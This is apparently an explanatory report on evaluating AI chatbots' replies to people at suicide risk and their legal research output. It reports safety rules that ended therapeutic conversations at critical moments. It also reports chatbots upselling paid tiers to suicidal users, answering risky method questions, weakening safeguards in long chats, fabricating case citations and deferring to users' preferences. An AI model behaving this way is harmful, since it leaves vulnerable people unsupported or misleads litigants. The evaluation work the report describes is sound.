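### What a safe reply has to do

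The system has to notice even hints that someone may be at risk, and then ask plainly whether they are thinking of suicide. Research has not found that asking gives people the idea, and a vague question is easy to dodge. The reply must not supply information about means, however the user frames the request. It has to offer help that is available where the person is, since the US crisis line is no use to someone in Lyon. The system should also stay in the conversation while the person decides whether to call.

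These duties can conflict, because a chatbot that refuses and shuts down the chat avoids supplying the means of suicide but leaves the person alone. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, cites a study in which safety rules harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments. In another study, 88% of the chatbots resumed the conversation after shutting down in response to escalating suicide risk.

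In *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, two chatbots responded to suicidal thoughts by suggesting that the user upgrade to a paid tier, and most of the chatbots tested rarely gave a crisis line unless prompted. The researchers found no direct encouragement of suicide, so a test that checked only for harmful content would have passed these replies.

Marking a reply takes clinical judgement, and clinicians often disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies about suicide, other mental health problems and emotional reliance were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Random yes-or-no answers would agree 50% of the time. A detailed marking scheme probably helps. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians rated simulated conversations using the marking scheme from VERA-MH, an open-source safety test. Their reliability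 score was 0.77, above the usual minimum of 0.70, and an automated judge using the same scheme mostly agreed with them.

*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a review, describes a study in which three language models from 2024 rated possible replies to suicidal people as more appropriate than specialists did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did better on this exercise than trained mental health professionals usually do, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well as untrained school staff.

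### Explicit questions and indirect signs

In August 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues published in *Psychiatric Services* the best-known test of how chatbots respond to different levels of suicide risk. According to HealthDay (2025), clinicians had sorted 30 hypothetical questions about suicide into five levels of risk. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly.

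The chatbots handled questions at the lowest and highest risk levels well. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. They were less consistent at the levels in between. 404 Media reported that ChatGPT gave direct answers to questions at the second-highest level 78% of the time, and some of those questions were about methods.

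Whether a chatbot should answer directly depends on the question. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* gives an example from the medium level, in which the user mentions suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. That person needs an answer, and a chatbot that declines may add to their sense that nobody will listen. The study shows which questions the chatbots answered directly, but directness alone isn't enough to judge whether a reply was safe.

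The good result at the top of the scale also rests on only six questions. Even if a chatbot was asked each one 100 times and refused every time, it could still answer up to about 39% of other questions of that kind, by the same calculation as for the clinic's unusual cases.

Explicit statements of suicidal intent are easier for a system to handle because the danger is clear from the words. Developers can also write thousands of examples and agree on the right response. An indirect statement usually has an innocent meaning that is far more common. Suppose 1,000 people write "I can't keep doing this", and 980 mean their job while 20 are thinking of suicide. Career advice would suit 98% of them. If the chatbot instead asks what they mean, and whether they have had thoughts of ending their life, 980 people have to send one more message and the other 20 have a chance to say they are thinking of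 suicide.

Intermediate risk is difficult to respond to even after the system has noticed it. When risk is very low or very high, the system can simply answer or refuse, but someone at intermediate risk needs a single reply that engages with them, asks more questions and offers help.

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* concludes that chatbots do adequately at the extremes of risk and fail in the middle. One study in the review doesn't fit this, because ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the most acute cases of veterans lower than mental health professionals did, and the least acute cases higher. McBain and colleagues tested whether chatbots recognise dangerous questions. A system can do that well and still be poor at recognising when a person is in danger, which the veterans' study tested.

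Developers have since replaced all these models, and independent results for the newest ones are scarce. Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) compared how several models handle crises and concluded that reliability depends heavily on safety work, not just on a model's size or whether it is open. A buyer therefore can't infer a model's reliability in a crisis from its general ability. McBain's 30 questions also circulate widely. *Beyond Simulations*, for example, used them to test a mental health chatbot called Ash and three GPT models. A team should write its own questions, because models may have been trained on McBain's.

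### The banner that disappeared

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a product from 2026 that can show a banner with the number of the 988 crisis line alongside its written reply. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts triggered the banner. According to Mount Sinai, the banner sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios and failed to appear when users described specific plans.

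Ramaswamy told Medical Brief that when a message about a 27-year-old patient with suicidal thoughts described only the symptoms, the banner appeared every time. When the researchers added normal lab results and changed nothing else, it appeared in none of 16 attempts. Perhaps the lab results made the message look like an ordinary medical query, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing how the trigger works. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the model is continuously updated.

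Counting banners doesn't show what the written replies advised, and some of that advice may have been good. But a team can easily copy the comparison by adding something irrelevant to each crisis message in its test, such as a cholesterol reading or a question about tomorrow's weather, and checking that the response stays the same.

### What an alarm is worth

Many services run a separate detector to flag conversations from people who may be at risk. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 conversations come from people at acute risk, and that the detector flags 95% of these (its sensitivity) and leaves 98% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It would catch 475 of the 500 and miss 25, but it would also raise 1,990 false alarms among the other 99,500 conversations. Only about one in five of its 2,465 alarms would be real.

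Developers can usually make a detector more sensitive at the cost of more false alarms, or the reverse. The first row below is the detector just described, and the other two show how different settings might perform:

| Sensitivity and specificity | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 98% | 475 | 25 | 1,990 | 19% |
| 99% and 95% | 495 | 5 | 4,975 | 9% |
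| 80% and 99.5% | 400 | 100 | 498 | 45% |

If the 100,000 conversations are one week's traffic and a reviewer needs 15 minutes per alarm, the detector in the first row creates 616 hours of work, enough to employ about 15 people full-time. They will spend most of their time on false alarms, and some will have to work at night. If the service hires only five, alarms will pile up and people in danger will wait for review.

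The harm from a false alarm depends on how the chatbot responds. A nurse asking about a patient can easily answer one question about her own safety. If the chatbot ends the conversation instead, she loses the information she needed, and a user who really is struggling may not mention it again after being cut off. A police visit can be frightening and even dangerous. It therefore makes sense for the chatbot to ask about safety on weak evidence, but to require much stronger evidence before contacting anyone else.

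OpenAI's own figures show how hard this is on a large scale. The company estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, besides the 0.15% with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On a base of 800 million users, the Australian Psychological Society calculates, the first figure means 560,000 people. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. (Some users appear in more than one group.)

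A detector with 98% specificity would wrongly flag about 16 million of those 800 million people every week. It would also be useless for estimating such small percentages, since it would flag 2% of users even if nobody were at risk. OpenAI's estimates must come from a far more specific method or one that corrects for false alarms. The estimate of suicidal planning could be too low, because it counts only users with explicit signs.

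OpenAI also reports large improvements in its models' replies, but their size depends on the comparison. On difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, its automated grading rated the October version of GPT-5 as 92% compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, up from 27% for the August version. Clinicians who compared the October version with the older GPT-4o found a much smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesired replies.

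### When a person answers the alarm

A suicide-risk alert is useful only if somebody can act on it. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes how this worked for Sona, a wellness chatbot supported by a clinical team.

In April 2026, 624 adults answered a depression questionnaire in the app, and 81 of them (13%) reported some thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Each of those answers triggered an alert to the team, and the user immediately saw a message with crisis contacts. Clinicians first tried to contact the user after 11 minutes on average, but reached only 25 of the 81.

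In July, the team repeated the exercise with 650 people who had at least mild symptoms, adding text messages and a language model that checked each conversation for signs of danger. Over a month, 172 people triggered 284 alerts, and clinicians reached 73 of those people (42%). Text messages probably helped, as they accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts.

The clinicians completed 71 risk assessments in this phase. They found no sign of suicide risk in 30, some risk but no current suicidal thoughts in 40, and acute risk in one. The person at acute risk had first triggered an alert at the start of the study, but the team had been unable to reach them by phone, email or text. A month later the person triggered another alert, replied to a text and described a plan. The clinician asked the county crisis service to check on them, and local police made contact. The person denied any intent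 to die and did not go to hospital.

The delay in this case came after detection. A dashboard that showed only alerts delivered and minutes to the first call would have looked excellent, so a service also has to report the share of people it reached. In the first phase, 48 of the 56 people the service couldn't reach later had at least one more conversation with Sona. This suggests testing whether it helps for the chatbot to mention the missed call and ask about safety when the person returns.

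In a separate test, Sona's detector flagged all 58 conversations in which experts had identified active suicidal thoughts, and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 others. At those rates, 44% of alarms in the example of 100,000 conversations would be real, but the share would fall to about 17% at the lower ends of the study's 95% confidence intervals. The 309 other conversations contained nothing that called for an alert, so the test left out the borderline cases that are hardest to classify.

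The detector read a conversation only after it had ended, so until then the user's safety depended on Sona's replies. Clinicians worked around the clock on weekdays but not at weekends, when 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations occurred. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the calls prevented harm. Seven participants who gave interviews were mostly glad that a person had called, though several were surprised, and one disliked having a stranger ask for emergency contacts.

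OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name another adult, such as a friend or relative, who may be notified if they seem to be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact has to accept the role. If software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a small trained team aims to review the case within an hour. The notification leaves out the conversation, which protects the user's privacy. The feature can't help people who never name anyone, and those with nobody to name may be among the most isolated.

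### Why long conversations are more dangerous

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might refer someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules.

A plausible reason is that earlier messages influence the chatbot's reply, an influence that can also lead it to reinforce a delusion. A disclosure largely determines the reply when it is the only message, but has less effect when it comes after two hundred turns of conversation.

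Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation with 200 replies is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Real failures are probably not independent, because an unsafe reply makes another more likely. They will therefore tend to cluster in fewer conversations, where they may do more harm.

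Short tests are misleading when safeguards weaken during a conversation. Suppose the failure rate is 0.1% for each of the first 100 turns and 0.9% for each of the next 100. The chance of at least one failure in the whole conversation is about 63%, but a failure would occur in only about 2% of tests that stop after 20 turns. A team should test conversations as long as those of its heaviest users and report failures by turn.

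OpenAI said in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of replies or of conversations. If 95% of replies were safe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 50 would be 92%.

Some risks appear only across several conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced short notes on earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. The company reported that safe responses improved by 39% in tests of suicide and self-harm risk across conversations, and by 50% within single long conversations. It gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The notes may contain mistakes, since their average score for factual accuracy was 4.34 out of 5.

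### The lawsuits

Several families have sued chatbot companies over deaths, and long conversations are central to some of their complaints. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT was a defective product that encouraged his suicide and gave him instructions. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denies causing his death. It argues that he broke its terms of use, that he had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT, and that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. The chat logs in OpenAI's filing are sealed, so outsiders can't check either account against them.

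More families have since sued OpenAI. In October 2026, the parents of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy filed a complaint in San Francisco. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that three months of conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy reinforced harmful ideas about life and death. They also allege that, 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five private complaints that week, and separate suits by eight state attorneys general over a wider range of alleged misconduct.

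These are still allegations. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families in a San Francisco courtroom waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

Other companies face similar claims. The best-known case against Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, concerns a 14-year-old boy who died after becoming attached to one of them. In January 2026, court filings showed that the company and Google had agreed in principle to settle that case and several others. A settlement would not establish what caused the boy's death. The father of an adult Gemini user is also suing Google, according to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*.

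The complaints can't show how often chatbots contribute to a death, because they describe only people who died or came to harm, and the plaintiffs chose the excerpts. Testers can still use them to write simulated conversations with the same features, without waiting for a verdict. For example, a simulated teenager might start with homework, move on to the meaning of life over several weeks, and first mention suicide at two in the morning.

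## Testing legal research and legal advice

Legal answers should be easier to test than replies to a person in crisis, because the tester can look up the case or statute that an answer relies on. The tester can quickly see whether the source exists. Checking whether it supports the answer takes longer, and the tester may need a lawyer to judge whether it applies to the person who asked.

### Seven kinds of error

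A citation to an American case contains several facts, and each can be wrong. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The opinion begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, a printed collection of decisions, and the cited passage is on page 767. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case in 1993.

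The first four errors in this table come from the study of real court filings. The other three can occur even when every detail of the citation is right.

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | The case doesn't exist, or the volume and page belong to a different case | Look up the citation |
| Wrong page reference | The passage is on page 514, but the citation gives 511 | Open the official page |
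| Altered quotation | "Must" in the opinion has become "may" | Search the opinion for the exact words |
| Misrepresented authority | A real case about late rent, cited for a rule about repairs | Read the opinion |
| Outdated law | A decision that a higher court later reversed | Check what happened to the case afterwards |
| Wrong jurisdiction | A tenant in Texas gets a rule from California | Know whose law governs the dispute |
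| False premise accepted | The user wrongly believes that every tenant has 60 days, and the answer builds on it | Know the law before reading the answer |

Errors further down the table are mostly harder to catch. Someone with no legal training can look up whether a cited case exists. To check that a case is still good law, lawyers usually use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision. A real case cited for the wrong point passes that check. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a quick skim may even confirm that the case concerns a related area of law.

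Even a careful reading of an opinion may not reveal that its law is outdated, because the change is in a later decision. The main citators, which track how later decisions treat a case, come with paid subscriptions. According to Hicks (2026), *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, the Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs the free case-law database CourtListener, is still building a free citator.

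An answer can cite a current case and describe it accurately but still apply the law of the wrong jurisdiction. A speaker in ABA Journal's *ABA Techshow* warned that an AI tool might supply case law that applies in San Antonio but not in El Paso. Both cities are in Texas, so checking that the case comes from the right state would not catch the error. A model can also accept a false premise from the user, who is the person least likely to notice the mistake.

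The wrong page reference is an exception to the order. It usually does little harm, but it is hard to check without a subscription.

### Measurements from 2024 and 2025

The early measurements are out of date for particular products, but they revealed patterns that testers should still look for. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked language models specific questions about real federal cases, such as what the court had decided. The error rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Meta's Llama 2. The models did worse on lower-court cases than on Supreme Court cases, and on less prominent cases. They also often accepted a false premise in the question.

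Thousands of later opinions may cite a landmark decision, while a trial court's ruling about a lease may appear only once in the training text. Many ordinary disputes depend on such obscure rulings, so a test built from famous cases will overstate how well a tool works for its users.

For some questions, including those about what a court had decided, Dahl and colleagues looked for errors by checking whether two answers from the same model contradicted each other. This method misses an error if the model gives the same wrong answer twice. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these answers by hand and found that only 42 were right. The original method had passed 115 of the 300, so at least 73 of the answers it passed were wrong.

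Legal publishers hoped that retrieval would solve the problem by giving the model real cases to cite. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested this in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). The commercial research tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Retrieval can prevent fabricated citations but still allow the errors lower in the table. A search may return a real but irrelevant case, and the model may describe it as if it settled the question.

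The company Vals AI published a more favourable result in its legal research report of October 2025. It gave about 200 research questions to three specialised legal products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers who worked without AI. All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, against 69% for the lawyers. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal products but scored lower on the quality of its supporting sources, with 70% against an average of 76% for the legal products.

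The results of these three studies don't form a trend, because the studies used different questions and definitions of an error. The two largest research services, Westlaw and Lexis, did not take part in the Vals report. The report does include a human baseline, which matters to a firm that would otherwise have an associate do the research.

### A newer model that invented more cases

Liu and colleagues at Princeton tracked one error, citing cases that don't exist, across eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They gave every model the same 92 drafting requests, which they wrote by working backwards from real court filings that contained invented cases. In one request, a judge has recommended that a woman should not be allowed to sue without paying the court fee, and the model has to write her objection and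 cite supporting cases.

The models produced more than 8,000 citations. The researchers looked them up in CourtListener and Westlaw, and counted a citation as fabricated if the case didn't exist or if its name and number belonged to different cases. About a quarter of the citations from GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best release of GPT-4o, in mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. That rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

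If the model fabricates each citation with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, a document with 15 citations contains at least one fabrication with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^15:

| Model | Fabrication rate | Average number in 15 citations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 3.8 | 99% |
| Best GPT-4o release | 1.23% | 0.2 | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 1.0 | 64% |

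At a rate of 6.57%, about two out of three such documents would contain at least one fabricated case. Real errors probably cluster here too. If fabrications always came in groups of three, only about a third of the documents would contain any, but the lawyer would still have to check every citation because they couldn't tell in advance which documents were affected.

The rate may have gone up because the newer models cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, than GPT-3.5 had. Later courts had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for the typical case from one of the GPT-4o models. Citing obscure cases can make an argument fit the client better, but Dahl's results suggest that it also makes errors more likely. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest fabrication rate.

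The fabrication rate in the experiment is probably higher than the rate for ordinary requests, because the researchers chose tasks on which AI had already failed. Real cases cited for the wrong point counted as correct, so the total share of faulty citations is higher than the experiment reported. A product that looks up each case before citing it should fabricate less than a model working from memory.

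There seems to be no published fabrication rate for legal citations from any model after GPT-5.1, but there are signs of improvement. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by *Nature*, of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, in which the newest models almost never invented academic sources. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, and this finding may not apply to legal citations because many court decisions are harder to find online than scientific papers. The analysis also found that newer models more often approve of what the user prefers, so they may be more likely to accept a false premise in a question.

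According to Hicks, the legal AI company Harvey recently tested AI-written briefs and found that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points the client did not need to give up, and dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Harvey sells legal AI, so it has an interest in which weaknesses get attention, but buyers can check any product for the same errors.

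A firm can also repeat the Princeton experiment on its own kind of work. If it wants a chance of less than 5% that a 15-citation document contains a fabrication, the rate per citation has to be below 1 − 0.95^(1/15), or 0.34%. By the 3/*n* rule, the firm needs about 880 citations without a fabrication to support that claim. They should come from many documents, because citations in one document share a subject and probably share errors.

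### Can software check the citations?

If a model writes faulty citations, another program might catch them. To test this, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They planted errors in half of them, for example by changing a page number or replacing a word or two of a quotation with synonyms. They also added the 300 model-written case descriptions from Dahl's study.

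The best checker was GPT-5 with search tools, which could take up to 30 steps per excerpt to search CourtListener, read opinions and look on the web. How well it did depended on the kind of error:

| Error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The name and number belong to different cases | 97.1% |
| Misrepresented authority | 84.0% |
| Altered quotation | 82.6% |
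| Wrong page reference | 18.2% |

The percentages imply that the first row covers only 31 citations, so by the 3/*n* rule the checker could miss nearly one in ten such citations. The checker did badly on page references because free databases often lack the official page numbers, so a more capable model with the same access would do little better.

Overall, GPT-5 had a recall (another word for sensitivity) of 82.8%, up from 63.1% without search tools. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were right, was only 47.6%. Researchers often combine the two figures in an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and comes to 60.5% here. For a law office the separate figures are more useful. In a batch of work with 100 errors, the checker would catch about 83 and raise about 91 false alarms. (The 82.8% may be generous. Weighted by how common each error is in the full set,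 the figures in the table average about 78%, perhaps because the researchers' formula can count an error twice if the checker flags it in two places.)

An even larger share of alarms would be false in a careful lawyer's brief, because it would contain fewer errors to catch. The same is true of a suicide-risk detector when few users are at risk.

Some of the false alarms involved obscure but real decisions, which a test of unusual cases should include. The test portion contained 129 correct citations that CourtListener could not find, many of them to decisions with only a Westlaw or Lexis number. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24% of these, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 flagged 66%.

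The test is also limited by its short excerpts. The typical excerpt had two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. GPT-5 still used up its 30 steps on 36.7% of the excerpts. The researchers also didn't plant any outdated law, wrong jurisdictions or false premises, so the test doesn't measure how well a checker would find those.

GPT-5 also found more than ten slips in the original, human-written briefs, including a citation to volume 216 that should have been to volume 276, so a checker like this can be useful as a second reader. A sensible office would use a plain database lookup to find nonexistent cases and have its lawyers read the rest.

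### Cases that courts have caught

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known record of such errors in real filings. His *AI Hallucination Cases* had listed 1,455 cases by 17 May. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his count was 2,334 cases worldwide in late November.

According to Hicks, most of the cases involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. LawDistrict, a commercial service, attributes about 60% of US cases to people without a lawyer, in an analysis reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). These figures don't show which group makes more mistakes per filing, because nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI. Lawyers' filings may also get closer scrutiny, since the other side often has a lawyer who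 can look up the cited cases.

Specialised products don't remove the risk of hallucinated case law. Most rulings do not identify the tool, but Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) lists the AI products of Westlaw and Lexis among those named, along with ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude. It also lists Grammarly, which many people use only for proofreading.

Charlotin's database counts only detected cases, so it can't provide an error rate. With few exceptions, it includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. A fabricated citation therefore gets into the database only if somebody notices it, the judge writes about it and Charlotin learns of the ruling. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of filings written with AI, which is unknown.

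Suppose, with invented numbers, that people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, that 2% contain a fabricated case, and that courts identify a tenth of those. The database gains 200 entries. The next year, people file 300,000 such documents, and better models have lowered the rate to 1%. If courts again identify a tenth, the database gains 300 entries, 50% more than the year before, even though the rate of fabrication has halved.

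The same problem affects the kinds of error in the record. Of the 3,609 errors that LawDistrict classified in US cases, 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. But fabricated cases are the easiest to catch. If courts caught half of all fabricated citations and only one in twenty misrepresentations, misrepresentation would actually be about five times as common as fabrication. The true detection rates are unknown, so a law firm can't use these percentages to determine which error to expect most often.

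Sources now disagree about whether the problem is growing. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the American South, wrote that it "shows no sign of abating", and in May Liu and colleagues described the number of affected filings as growing steadily. Their chart shows a cumulative total, which cannot fall even when new cases do. Robert reports that new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

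Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more rulings. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the ruling, 944 cases date from before 2026 and 462 from the first quarter, 1,406 in all. Only about 49 of the 1,455 cases listed on 17 May could therefore have come from the second quarter. That quarter was then half over, and its count has since reached 435. Rulings evidently take weeks or months to reach the database, or at least did in the spring, so the fourth-quarter figure of 117 is probably far too low and the third-quarter figure may still rise a little. A real decline since the winter is plausible, but the figures cover only the errors that judges notice.

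Charlotin himself thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The total of 2,334 is small compared with the 633,000 civil cases pending in the US federal courts in 2025, a figure that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson take from official statistics in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*. But the total covers only what courts caught, so it can't show that undetected errors are few.

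### Sanctions and verification rules

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for the opinions, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. According to Charlotin's summary, the judge did so mainly because the lawyers had stood by the fake cases when challenged.

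Penalties have since become much heavier in the worst cases. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes the trademark case *Flycatcher*, in which a lawyer's brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After he filed more false citations in reply to the court's questions, the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial. In October 2026 the court also ordered payment of $38,877.59 in fees and costs. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the law firm that discovered their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

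A lawyer's response once an error is discovered can matter as much as the error itself. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and concluded that the seriousness of the error sets a starting point, which candour, delay or concealment often changes. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer for citing two non-existent cases but imposed no further penalty, partly because he was contrite and the cases supported a legal standard that nobody disputed. He had copied the citations from another brief, so fabricated citations can spread to lawyers who never used AI for their own briefs. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that the court also expressed some concern that the opposing lawyers had missed the errors.

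Judges are often more lenient about AI mistakes made by people who have no lawyer. New York state judges have not been imposing large fines on non-lawyers for these mistakes, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). But a person who cites a case that a language model invented can still lose the argument that depended on it.

Some courts' rules now explicitly require filers to check the authorities they cite. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's rules that requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Checking that a case exists is easy, but someone has to read it to check that it is cited accurately. The quoted words also don't mention whether the law is still current, so a filing could satisfy their literal terms and still rely on a decision that a higher court has reversed.

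A verification rule is also harder for some people to follow than for others. A law firm has Westlaw, while a tenant may have only a phone and a free database with gaps. Canada's free database, CanLII, covers every jurisdiction, so one tribunal could reasonably say that checking a case takes a simple search. Liu and colleagues want American courts to make all opinions free to read. They also want court guides for people without a lawyer to explain that AI can invent cases and to show how to look up a case.

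The final human review can also miss errors. In October 2026 an appeals court removed a federal judge in Mississippi from a case about teaching on diversity, after he issued an order containing a non-existent decision, invented excerpts of legislation and statements from people who did not exist. A law clerk had drafted it with an AI tool, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). A developer who plans to rely on professional review should therefore test it by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many the reviewers find.

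### The same problem in three cities

Most of these tests concern case citations, which matter to people who file court documents. Someone with a dispute at home or at work more often needs to know what the local law says. *Place Matters* (2025) tested this with situations from Reddit posts seeking legal advice on family, housing, employment, crime and traffic problems. Leading models summarised the law that would apply to each situation in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Manual checks found hallucinations in 45% of answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

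The person's problem stayed the same and only the place changed. This makes the comparison fairer than using separate exams on Australian and Californian law, since the Australian exam might be harder. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the training text contains more about American law.

Newer models may well do better in all three cities, especially with retrieval. The difference between the cities is still a warning for anyone who buys a product because of American test results. All three are large, rich, English-speaking cities whose laws are online, and a small town's rent ordinance would probably be harder. An advice service should therefore treat each place it covers as a separate case group.

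### When the missing fact is a date

An answer can also be wrong when it is based on the correct local rule. Suppose a city gives tenants ten days to answer an eviction notice, counted from service (formal delivery). A notice the landlord hands over counts as served that day, while a mailed notice counts as served five days after mailing. On 12 October a tenant writes, "I have an eviction notice dated 5 October. How long do I have to reply?"

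| What happened | Date of service | Last day to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord handed over the notice on 5 October | 5 October | 15 October |
| The landlord mailed it on 5 October | 10 October | 20 October |
| The landlord dated it 5 October but handed it over on 9 October | 9 October | 19 October |

The message fits all three rows. If most landlords in the city send these notices by mail, a model that favours the common answer will give 20 October as the deadline. It may cite the right ordinance and add the days correctly. A tenant who got the notice by hand, relies on that answer and replies on 19 October is four days late and may lose the home without a hearing.

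The system has to ask the tenant how the notice arrived, because no legal database records that, so retrieval can't find it. Until the tenant answers, the system can say that the deadline may be as early as 15 October, which is safe in every row because nothing stops a tenant from replying early.

A tester can turn the example into a pair of cases. One message includes the date and manner of delivery, and the right reply gives the exact deadline. The other leaves them out, and the right reply asks for them and gives the earliest possible deadline in the meantime. A reply to the second message that confidently gives a single deadline should fail even if it matches the one the tester had in mind, because the same reply would mislead a tenant with a different deadline.

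### What legal benchmarks supply in advance

A benchmark question about the same rule would probably begin, "On 5 October, the landlord handed the tenant a notice." The question's writer would include these details knowing that the deadline depends on the date and manner of delivery. A lawyer picks out such facts in the first interview, so Lou and Shin treat benchmark scores as an upper bound on how well a model would perform for people without a lawyer.

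A low benchmark score is still a good reason to reject a product, because a model that miscalculates the deadline when it has every fact is unlikely to do better with fewer. A product with a high score needs a second test, with messages in the user's own words. To be fair, that test has to let the chatbot ask for missing facts, which multiple-choice questions never allow. The simulated client should therefore know the delivery date but not volunteer it.

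*Place Matters* is a partial test, because its situations came from people describing their own problems. But its checkers assessed whether the model summarised a law correctly, so a correct summary of the ten-day rule would pass even if nobody asked how the notice arrived.

### Marking the legal basis as well as the answer

Another proposal is to judge a legal answer by whether it shows its legal basis, as well as by whether it is right. The answer "You have until 20 October" gives the tenant nothing to check. A more useful answer would give the same date, cite the section of the ordinance, and state that the ten days run from service and that the date assumes the landlord mailed the notice on the 5th. A tenant whose landlord delivered the notice by hand could then see that the assumption is wrong. An adviser at a legal-aid office could also check this answer in a few minutes, instead of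 researching the question from the beginning.

A model can also invent the legal basis for its answer. A made-up section number looks as official as a real one and may make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who doesn't look it up. So the marker has to look up each source and confirm that it exists, supports the answer's claim, is still in force and applies in the relevant jurisdiction. Magesh and colleagues partly did this by counting an answer as a hallucination if its source did not support it. The separate Vals score for source quality follows the same idea.

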